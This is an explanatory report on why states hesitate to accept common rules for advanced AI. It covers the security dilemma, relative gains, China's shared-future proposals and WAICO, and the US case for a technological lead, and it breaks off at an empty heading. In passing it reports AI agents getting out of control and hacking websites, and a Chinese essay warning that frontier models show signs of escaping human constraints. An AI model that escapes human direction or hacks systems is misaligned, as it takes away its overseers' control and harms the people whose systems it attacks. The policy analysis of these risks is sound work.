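# National security and common international rules for advanced AI

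## Why states hesitate to accept common rules on AI

Common rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are obligations that several states accept, by treaty or political promise, on how they and their companies build and use AI. The hardest arguments concern advanced AI, also called frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The subject has risen quickly on the diplomatic agenda. In the UN debate of September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022, according to the session's chair, quoted in The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026).

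Talks on common rules for AI have not produced agreement. In November 2026, Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" that would stifle "SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, though researchers use superintelligence only for AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Trump's refusal is unusually blunt, but the reasons for hesitating predate this administration, and other governments share many of them.

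### What a rule could require

Most of what a common rule might require falls under four duties: to report, to test, to refrain and to admit inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives sample rules for each. Under a duty to report, a state would ensure that its developers disclose every frontier model and the computing power used to train it, often counted in operations. A duty to test might require developers to measure how far a new model eases access to weapons of mass destruction, and to address any unmanageable risk before wide release. A duty to refrain could mean halting work on a model for as long as its dangers remain out of control. Under a duty to admit inspectors, a state might let outsiders interview laboratory staff, or attach monitoring devices that both sides have vetted to the chips in its data centres.

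Nuclear arms control offers a precedent for inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and reports apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council. If a country refuses inspection, others may presume that it is hiding something.

Some duties would burden states more than others. Reporting reveals how far along a country is, and testing takes time. A halt means giving up the capability itself. Inspection could expose a model's "weights", the learned numbers that make up the model, to theft, and these are the most valuable thing an AI company owns. A rule may also not be worth its burdens even if states can check compliance. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model used fewer than some number of operations does not show that the limit reduces any danger, and they treat the design of rules that do reduce danger as an unsolved problem.

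States hesitate to accept a rule when they would have to give up something they want to do, trusting a rival's promise to do the same. They accept restraint easily when they already think it wise. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they made no formal agreement, and neither side's restraint depended on the other's. Each thought the policy wise for its own reasons.

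### A product, a weapon and a hazard

Advanced AI is harder to classify than nuclear weapons because it is also sold as a commercial product, as events in 2026 show. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. It set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations harden their systems, and the group grew to 150 members in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards that block sensitive questions on cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government restricted foreign access to both models under its export controls, the laws that limit sales of chips, equipment or models abroad, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the market. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by mid-July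 Washington had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users.

Within ten weeks, one family of models had been a public danger, a defensive tool for chosen partners, a commercial product and a controlled strategic good. Any rule on such a system affects all four roles at once. The trade ministry, the armed forces and the safety regulator each have a legitimate interest in it, and their interests conflict. The hardware raises the same difficulty. In a July 2026 speech covered by UNOG Newsroom's *AI Governance*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that powerful AI chips meant for civilian use are moving to the battlefield.

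The word "hazard" also covers several risks that call for different rules, one of which is misuse by non-state groups. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the worry that small groups or individuals could gain biological capabilities once confined to advanced state laboratories. Rival governments have similar interests here, since none wants a terrorist group to have such capabilities. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the purpose of the AI talks that followed the May 2026 summit in Beijing in similar terms. The natural remedies are testing models before release and controlling access to them, but these work only as well as the least careful developer applies them. Anyone can modify an openly downloadable model, and doing so may remove its original safeguards.

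Accidents and loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm. An accident may involve nothing more than defective code or a mistaken recommendation in a power grid. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the risks that concern both Washington and Beijing include agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) that got out of control and hacked websites. A country gets limited protection from its own caution. As Baker and colleagues observe, a state that develops its systems carefully while others do not may face the same hazard from foreign systems and have a weaker AI industry of its own. This is a strong argument for a common rule, but until one exists it is an equally strong argument against being the first to act.

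Escalation between states is a different problem, because much of the damage comes from how governments interpret an event. Xiao and colleagues fear that officials in a crisis may be unable to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and that a cyber incident involving AI could look like intentional escalation. Limits on training would do little to prevent such misreadings. An incident channel, an agreed line through which governments alert each other to dangerous AI events, might do more and would cost far less.

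Governments do not agree on how large these hazards are. The Straits Times reports that Trump has called AI risk a "hoax" and told the UN in September that people had vastly overblown it. Two months later in Shenzhen, he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed very careful managing. A government whose view falls between those two statements will not give up much for a common rule.

### The security dilemma

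Governments might fail to agree on common rules even if they all took the hazards of AI seriously and none wished to attack another. The reason is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them must worry about attack. To escape the power of others, they gather power themselves, which makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst.

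Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Individuals can usually protect themselves without this effect, for example by putting bars on their windows. But before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping lanes, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid German trade and cut off German colonies, whatever Britain intended.

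AI that finds software flaws puts states in the same position. Suppose a government wants a model like Mythos only to repair its own banks and power stations. The list of flaws it uses for repairs would serve just as well for breaking into a neighbour's. The neighbour cannot tell which use the government intends, so it must plan for both. Its sensible response is to build such a model too, which creates a new threat to the first government.

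Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends above all on how much a state loses if it cooperates and the other side cheats. A state with a wide margin of safety can wait to see what its rival does. In the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States could survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly end in catastrophe. The dispute over AI is similar. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, no margin is wide enough and restraint looks reckless. If a country that falls a year behind can catch up, it can safely sign first and watch what others do. Much of the disagreement over common rules is about which of these is true, and nobody can settle that by observation in advance.

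Jervis also argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive forces look different from offensive ones. AI models that find software flaws do not meet the second condition, because attackers and defenders can use the same model. Whether they give defence the advantage probably depends on who gets them first and how quickly everyone else installs the patches.

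Domestic politics shows some sign of the dilemma. Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China appeared to be retreating from stricter proposals on large-scale AI, with each side anxious not to fall behind. But technology lobbyists in Washington had been arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's advantage to China, and companies have their own reasons to dislike such rules. Fear of a rival may have driven the retreat, or it may only have provided a respectable argument for it.

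### Relative gains

A second obstacle is that states may care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with their rivals, as well as how much they gain themselves. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) centres on this concern and attacks the view that international institutions could bring self-interested states to cooperate. Grieco argued that a state with nobody to protect it must ask what its partner might later do with a larger share of the gains. It may therefore turn down a deal that offers it large benefits because its partner would benefit more.

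Grieco expressed the idea in a formula. Let V be a state's own payoff, W its partner's, and k its sensitivity to the gap between them. The value of the deal to the state is then

U = V − k(W − V)

*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout 1992) gives a numerical example of how a state may refuse an agreement that benefits it because its partner would gain more. The state expects 25 units and its partner 60. The state values the deal at its own gain minus the 35-unit gap multiplied by k, its sensitivity to such gaps. If k is 0.7, the deal is worth 0.5 and the state just accepts. If k is 1, the deal is worth −10 and the state refuses, even though it would have gained 25 units. The threshold is about 0.71. This sensitivity should be low between close allies and is presumably high between Washington and Beijing.

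Chip sales are the clearest AI example. When an American firm sells high-end AI chips abroad, the firm earns money and the buyer gains the means to train powerful models. Baker and colleagues (2025) count more than a dozen countries to which the United States restricts these sales. The United States loses revenue as a result, and it blocks harmless uses as well as military ones. In Grieco's terms, it gives up a gain of its own to deny a rival a greater one. This does not fully explain the restrictions, because Washington also fears particular military uses of the chips, and would even if it did not care who was ahead.

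Lieshout thought Grieco was too pessimistic because Grieco's formula compares the two partners with each other but leaves out what happens if they fail to agree. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains more from it. The threat of losing control of AI could lead states to accept common rules in the same way, provided that governments believe in it.

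In the model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) traces states' concern with relative gains to the constraints they face rather than to their preferences, so the concern changes when those constraints change. Negotiators therefore need not persuade a government to stop caring who is ahead if they can design an agreement whose benefits are hard to use against another state. Shared methods for testing models look safer in this respect than shared models. The concern is strongest between two rivals and fades as competitors multiply, which makes agreement on AI harder because two countries hold most of the capability.

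### Security interests and development interests

States want development as well as security. Their security interest lies in preventing attack, coercion and subversion, and their development interest lies in growth, skills, industry and public services that work. In the largest powers, the two interests overlap. Baker and colleagues quote the Chinese policy discussion as saying that "[f]ailing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and many American senators would say the same of the United States.

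States that train no frontier models have their own reasons to hesitate. The United States and China hold most of the advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability, and many other countries depend on technology that they neither develop nor fully control, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). These countries must often choose between proprietary American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. A halt on frontier training would take nothing directly from a country that trains no frontier models, and might even make that country safer. But its government could lose a share in the benefits of AI and a say in rules that others may write without it.

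The potential economic gains from AI are uncertain but large enough to explain why developing countries give them priority. The World Bank said in August 2026 that AI could give these countries a century's worth of development in a decade if they act quickly on gaps in power, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund was far more cautious in July, estimating that AI could add about 4 per cent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over ten years under the right circumstances, or roughly 0.4 per cent a year. Both forecasts depend on investment that poor countries have yet to make. According to The Straits Times, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries cannot be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere" or just receive standards that they had little part in shaping.

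Governments showed the same preference in the more than 1,500 written submissions the UN gathered before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. They were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). That ranking combines rich and poor governments, so the ministers' own speeches are better evidence of what poorer states want.

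Some countries put AI capacity before safety partly because safety depends on capacity. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, write from Southeast Asia that safe AI governance is impossible without trained regulators, auditors and judges, and without tools for testing. A ministry that cannot evaluate a frontier model cannot tell whether the model is safe or whether its maker has kept to a common rule. A treaty that offers only restraint gives a country in this position little reason to sign, which is why some of the sample rules that Baker and colleagues list would oblige the leading states to share access to their models.

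### Five positions

There are five competing positions on how states should handle advanced AI. China's government proposes common rules within a "community with a shared future for mankind", its official vision of an order in which states keep their sovereignty and pursue security and development together. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement dates from July 2026, is part of that effort. A second camp, strong in Washington, prefers to rely on a technological lead and on deterrence. A third wants limited agreements between the United States and China on a few shared dangers, a fourth wants binding limits on AI development itself, and a fifth wants rules that all states make together through the United Nations. The camps disagree about whether restraint benefits the state that accepts it, whether anyone can check compliance without exposing secrets,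 and how a treaty can leave room for national security.

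## China's proposal: AI rules for a community with a shared future

China's government derives its AI proposals from a theory of world order that it calls the "community with a shared future for mankind". The theory holds that countries now depend on one another so heavily that none can stay prosperous or safe at the others' expense. Chinese officials have applied the phrase to trade, disease, climate and the internet as well as AI, so often that foreign readers tend to skip it. But it explains much of what Beijing wants from other governments on AI, and why its official proposals deal far more with access to the technology than with limits on it.

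### Where the idea comes from

Hu Jintao used the phrase "community with a shared future" in the report to the Communist Party congress of November 2012. Xi Jinping, who succeeded Hu as Party leader that month, presented it to a foreign audience in Moscow the following March. Early English versions read "community of common destiny", until official translators settled on "shared future". Xi gave the fullest account of the idea at the UN's Geneva office in January 2017. The Party wrote it into the Party constitution that October, and the legislature added it to the state constitution in 2018. A Chinese diplomat who drafts an AI proposal therefore has little choice but to include it.

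Two later initiatives made the idea more specific. Xi announced the Global Security Initiative in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable security", a phrase Xi had used since 2014, and respect for sovereignty, the UN Charter and every country's "legitimate security concerns". It includes "indivisible security", the principle that no state should strengthen its own security by weakening another's. Russia had used the same principle to oppose NATO enlargement, so many European governments distrusted the initiative. The Global Governance Initiative followed in September 2025, with five principles: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and practical results. China's government lists AI among the fields where it thinks international rules lag behind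 events.

Under the principle of indivisible security, states should not seek safety at their neighbours' expense. Herz's point about the security dilemma was that states do this without wishing to, so a government can sincerely endorse common security and still frighten the country next door. The principle reduces that fear only if states act on it in ways their neighbours can observe.

### What the principles mean for AI

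Sovereign equality means that every state has the same legal standing, whatever its size or political system. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, applies this principle to AI as an equal right for all countries to develop and use it. The initiative also calls on suppliers of AI products to respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to and obey their laws. The equal right to develop AI benefits small countries that hope to build their own models, and it benefits China when other states deny it chips. The initiative also protects governments from outside criticism by opposing the use of AI to interfere in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order".

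Common security is the view that a state cannot gain lasting security by making its rivals insecure. Xi put this view more pointedly in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, when he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He named no country, but American export controls are the obvious target. He also offered no test for telling an overstretched security claim from a legitimate one.

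The last principle is to give development and security equal weight. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a sentence that uses it may refer to faulty software, hackers, political stability or human control over AI. Development and *anquan* usually do not conflict; a diagnostic tool that fails, for example, helps neither the hospital nor the company that made it. Development and *anquan* do conflict when a more capable model would be very valuable but might also escape its developers' control. A government cannot work out from "equal weight" what to do in that case. A usable rule would need a threshold, such as a dangerous capability that bars a model's release until the developer has dealt with it.

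The formula is popular nonetheless, because governments put capacity-building first in their submissions to the UN and Beijing tells them that safety need not slow their growth. Leaders of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian grouping that includes China, Russia and India, adopted similar wording, promising to respect national sovereignty and to balance development and security in AI regulation, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

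### From principle to policy

The 2023 initiative was China's first general proposal for governing AI worldwide, and nearly every sentence in it uses the word "should". A common rule might impose four duties: to report, to test, to refrain and to admit inspectors. The initiative comes closest to a duty to test. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs proposes a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk, but does not say who would test, against what standard or by when. The ministry also says that research bodies should make sure AI always remains under human control, and should build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. On reporting, it asks only for more exchange of information, and it does not mention inspectors.

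The proposal places its clearest restraints on states that withhold AI and hardly any on states that build it. Under the proposal, major countries in particular should take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI, which commits them to very little. The wording on access is firmer. China opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, as well as disruption of the supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures".

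The initiative also supports UN discussions on a new international institution to govern AI. This provision has mattered more than most of the others because it gave Chinese diplomats an institution to work toward.

China's next step was a thirteen-point plan, which Premier Li Qiang presented at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 and which Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) printed in full. The plan describes AI as an "international public good" and deals mainly with innovation, infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and help for poorer countries. One point, on safety, recommends that states assess risks promptly, sort AI systems by level of risk, share information about threats and set up emergency procedures. The last two recommendations could become duties if governments agreed on the details an incident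 channel needs, such as who must tell whom, about what and how quickly.

In his 2026 speech, Xi went further on the dangers of AI, calling for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control". Each government would take most of these measures domestically. Internationally, Xi asked states to align their development strategies, rules and technical standards and to form a consensus-based framework "at an early date", but a state could agree to all of these proposals without changing what it does.

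The only measurable promises in the speech concern aid, and they commit China alone. Over five years, China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system called MAZU. It will also set up AI application centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The training comes to 1,000 places a year for the whole developing world. That is useful to a ministry with three people working on AI, but it will not close the gap that Xi described. Outsiders can count the places and centres to check whether China has kept its word, which they could not do with the speech's appeals on safety.

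### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

The most tangible result of the Chinese programme is WAICO, the intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, which Li proposed in July 2025. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said then that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, as Outlook Business reported in *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. China invited all governments to join, but before the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026 none had formally announced that it would, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

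Twenty-nine states signed that day. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), says the new body is independent and people-centred and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The body aims to promote international cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, describes WAICO's structure in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Membership is open to every state. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups, and it can admit any non-member state or intergovernmental organisation as an observer.

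WAICO has three priorities. It will build AI capacity in developing countries through training, joint research and technological cooperation. It will match countries that need AI applications with countries that supply them, and encourage joint open-source projects. It will also support the UN, including by helping to carry out the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The guidelines that Ma put first in 2025 are not among these priorities. But RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source.

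Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The table follows SESEC's grouping, which counts Russia as Asian.

| Region | Founders, 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
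| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries have nearly half of the world's land and people, though China alone accounts for well over a third of that population. The United States, Japan, India, Britain and all members of the European Union are not among them.

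The number of signatories has since reached 38. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *Decision on Approving the Agreement on Establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China was the first signatory to approve it and said that preparations for full operation were continuing, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). *Russia Became a Co-founder of the World Organisation for Cooperation in AI*, on the Russian site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but this may apply only to Russia, whose decree accepting the agreement took effect that day.

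None of the official descriptions of the agreement mentions a binding safety duty, such as a test that developers must pass, a requirement to report large models, inspections or a limit on training. The Chinese ministry lists purposes, SESEC adds the organs and priorities, and the post-Soviet communications body lists functions. The Russian government's summary, in Interfax's *Russia Became a Co-founder of the World Organisation for Cooperation in AI*, is much the same. International inspection of AI laboratories would be so new that the founders would hardly have left it out of their announcements. The agreement is a treaty, so members take on legal obligations by joining, but the obligations that governments have described come with membership and do not restrict what a member may build.

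The Council could add to this later through guidelines or working groups, but these would apply only to its members' developers, and few members have any frontier developers. If WAICO agreed to limit dangerous training, the limit would apply mainly to Chinese companies and not to American ones, so China has little reason to propose it.

### A stronger version: the World Internet Conference study

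Some experts close to the Chinese government have proposed much more. In December 2025, the World Internet Conference, an international organisation that China founded and hosts in Beijing, published a study, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led it with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and its writers and contributors include staff of Chinese state research institutes, Alibaba and Tencent. The study is not government policy, but it uses official vocabulary throughout, and its preface invokes the shared-future vision.

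Zeng and colleagues want a UN platform for AI safety with a mandate from the General Assembly. It would set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and international conventions would gradually oblige member states to comply. The proposal combines features of existing institutions: the UN climate panel's scientific assessments, the aviation organisation's technical rules, governments' peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, and the World Health Organization's system for reporting outbreaks.

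Several of the proposals would bind companies as well as states. Developers would have to do standardised risk assessments and share the results while they build models and allocate computing power. States would report on high-risk models across borders. In an emergency, governments would coordinate rapidly to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. The richest and most advanced countries would have heavier duties, as under the UN climate convention.

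Zeng and colleagues do not say what evidence would trigger an emergency halt, or who could order one over the objections of the country concerned. For verification, they point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but its inspectors measure nuclear material, and Zeng and colleagues do not say what an AI inspector would measure. The platform would continuously assess each country's compliance, and the main penalty for violations would be damage to the country's reputation. Some of the institutions they take as models are also weaker than they look. The World Health Organization, for instance, cannot send investigators into a country that refuses them.

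Even so, the study shows that the shared-future idea can accommodate binding duties. Chinese officials who wanted to propose such duties could take the list from an organisation in Beijing, without abandoning the official theory or inventing a new vocabulary.

### The case for the approach

Zeng and colleagues argue that models, data and attacks cross borders easily, so no government can protect its people just by regulating its own companies. They conclude that cooperation is the most rational choice, even for rivals. They cite a Brookings analysis of an American chip rule to argue that export controls have not effectively stopped the spread of AI and may erode the lead of the countries that impose them. They also argue that controls and closed blocs, which they call "small cliques", turn technical questions into political ones and restrict the flow of information, which leaves everyone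 worse at judging risks and responding to crises.

The two claims are hard to combine. China has less to complain about if controls barely slow anyone down, and an American who fears Chinese military AI will count it as a success if they do slow China down. But the second claim is better, and it does not depend on the first. A control might deny a rival some chips and still make the world more dangerous if the rival responds by hiding its accidents and refusing to discuss its models.

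For example, Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for repairing software flaws, has no Chinese members, yet banks and hospitals in rival countries run much of the same software. An unrepaired system in Shanghai can become a base for attacks on systems elsewhere, and a criminal who steals a powerful model can use it against members and non-members alike. But a list of flaws that helps a Chinese hospital would also help Chinese military hackers. Common security gives governments a reason to look for ways to share repairs without sharing the means of attack, but it does not provide a method.

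Legitimacy also counts in China's favour. Most of WAICO's members had little influence over earlier AI rules, and a government that helped to write a rule is more likely to enforce it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch that every nation needs "a seat at the table" and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative. The members also have practical reasons to take part. Caixin Global reported that Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. If such countries train regulators and engineers through WAICO, they will be better able to apply a safety rule when one exists.

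Finally, a weak agreement can be strengthened over time. The 2023 initiative recommends a gradual approach, which worked for the ozone layer. The 1985 ozone convention required very little beyond research and exchange of information, but within two years governments had added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The UN climate convention of 1992 also began with general duties, but global emissions kept rising for decades. Ozone diplomacy succeeded partly because substitutes for the chemicals were within reach and the United States wanted limits. Frontier AI has no obvious substitute, and no leading power is asking for binding limits on it.

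### Objections and Chinese replies

The most common complaint is that the language is too vague to bind anyone. Chinese officials can reply that wide agreement requires general wording, and that 38 countries would never have signed a technical code. That reply is fair for a first document but less convincing after three years. In that time the texts on access have become more specific, giving numbers of training places and naming regional centres, while those on safety have stayed general.

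Vagueness also lets governments apply the principles selectively. China opposes unilateral measures that disrupt the AI supply chain, yet since 2023 it has restricted exports of gallium, germanium and later several rare earths, some of which chipmakers need. Beijing says its export licensing is lawful and aimed at military uses. Washington defends its chip controls in nearly the same words. A workable principle would have to make clear whether China's restrictions, the US controls or both are an overstretch.

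Chinese officials have not really explained how to reconcile open-source release with preventing misuse. The 2023 initiative favours releasing AI under open-source terms and also calls for joint efforts to keep it away from terrorists. Both are possible for most models, but not for one that could help someone make a biological weapon, because anyone can download it and strip out the safeguards. Open release benefits poor countries, and Guterres praised China's open models in Shanghai for that reason. But a serious rule against misuse would have to name some capabilities that nobody, including Chinese companies, may release openly.

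Another worry is that sovereignty will block inspection, because if each state is the sole judge of its own affairs, no outsider can check its laboratories. The Chinese reply is strong. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so accepting inspection is an exercise of sovereignty, and China has consented before. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit Chinese chemical plants, and it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect some of its civilian nuclear sites. Sovereignty therefore doesn't rule out inspection, though advanced AI is far more sensitive than a chemical plant. No official Chinese text proposes to admit inspectors for AI or sets out terms on which China might. The same is true of the United States.

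Critics also suspect that WAICO exists to extend Chinese influence. SESEC compares it with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, and leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or the quiet adoption of Chinese-led standards. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and China is by far the strongest AI power among the members. An organisation that matches countries in need of AI with suppliers could send a lot of business to Chinese companies. Other members also hope to benefit commercially. The office of Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, told Interfax that membership would help to promote Russian technology in foreign markets.

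China answers that any country may join WAICO and that it supports the UN rather than competing with it. Zeng and colleagues add that developed countries already dominate AI standards and leave latecomers to pay for compliance. There is truth in this, and a country can take a training course without losing its independence. Many members also keep close ties with Washington or Brussels. But to outsiders, a body without the United States or the European Union looks like one more bloc, even if any country may join. Much will depend on how the Council votes, who funds the budget and who runs the Secretariat. SESEC reported after the signing that members had not yet settled the leadership and governance. If WAICO approved standards that Chinese companies disliked, or recommended foreign models on equal terms, the suspicion would be much weaker.

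### How seriously China takes the risk at home

A government might talk about loss of control only to attract partners or embarrass a rival. Its officials' discussions with each other and their requirements for domestic companies are better evidence of what they believe.

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (LessWrong, 2026). *Qiushi* exists to tell Party officials how to think about policy, so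 concern about losing control of AI is probably now respectable at high levels. But the essay does not commit the leadership to a policy, and a government that fears losing control of AI may also fear that a rival will build it first.

Chinese law is more concrete than the proposal. China has had binding rules on public generative AI services since 2023, including safety assessments for some of them, and added rules on labelling AI-generated content in 2025. These apply to companies regardless of US policy. They deal largely with chatbot output to the public, including politically sensitive material, and much less with whether developers could lose control of a powerful system. The national AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, covers loss of control, but only as non-binding guidance.

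China has been slower to produce a general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, part of the retreat that Baker and colleagues noticed in both countries. The direction now seems to have changed again. On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). How strong this is as evidence depends on what the standards require. Better labels and more paperwork would place little burden on Chinese developers. If the law required them to test for loss of control before release, and to hold back a profitable model that failed, China would be accepting a kind of domestic restraint that it has not yet proposed internationally.

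## The case for relying on a technological lead and deterrence

The US government takes the opposite view to China's and holds that the United States is safest when it is ahead. On this view, a lead in AI protects the country, gives it leverage over rivals and gives it time to make the technology safe, whereas common rules restrain only the states that obey them. Some people who fear AI far more than Trump does, including the head of Anthropic, accept much of this argument but want to use part of the lead to slow down.

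### Washington's case

The White House set out its strategy in *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan describes AI as a race that the United States and its allies must win, because the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. It calls for lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres at home, sales of complete packages of American chips, models and applications to friendly countries, and stricter enforcement of export controls against China. It also accuses international AI bodies of favouring burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct.

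Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, took the argument to the UN Security Council that September, rejecting all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump told the General Assembly much the same a year later, giving as his reason that "whoever wins super intelligence, wins" (he meant AI in general). According to RedState's *Trump* (2026), he added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies would rein in the technology if they had to, but that his government would "only encourage" it. When Trump opposed "globalist regulation" in Shenzhen in November 2026, he was restating a position his administration had taken fourteen months earlier.

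The US government objects to an international body with authority over American companies, but it seems to object much less to a deal that it negotiates itself and can leave. In his 2025 speech to the UN, Trump offered to lead work on an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons, and in September 2026 the White House took steps towards an incident hotline with China.

History gives some support to the claim that rules restrain only those who obey them. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme, although the United States had already closed its own. But the convention had no inspectors, so the case is evidence mainly against rules without inspection. American restraint did not depend on Soviet honesty either. Richard Nixon gave up germ weapons in 1969 because he thought they added little to the country's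 security, and few people in Washington think that about AI.

Officials rarely explain how a lead would protect the country. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much fuller explanation in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He asked readers to imagine powerful AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, which could assign ten million each to military strategy, making drones and weapons research. He wrote that a nation three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

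Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that a better AI model does not by itself give a country a stronger military. The country must still find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and move the drones to the battlefield, and China is strong in manufacturing. A country could also lead in cyber attack and trail in robotics. Bauschard accepts that the United States needs AI for its defence, but asks which capability gap would let one side do what to the other. Nuclear weapons raise a similar doubt, since they should deter conquest whoever has the better models. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), counters that AI might find nuclear submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that this may prove impossible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume so. His fear is reasonable, but Chinese officials have just as much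 reason for it, since they cannot be sure what an American lead would do to their own deterrent.

### Export controls and copied models

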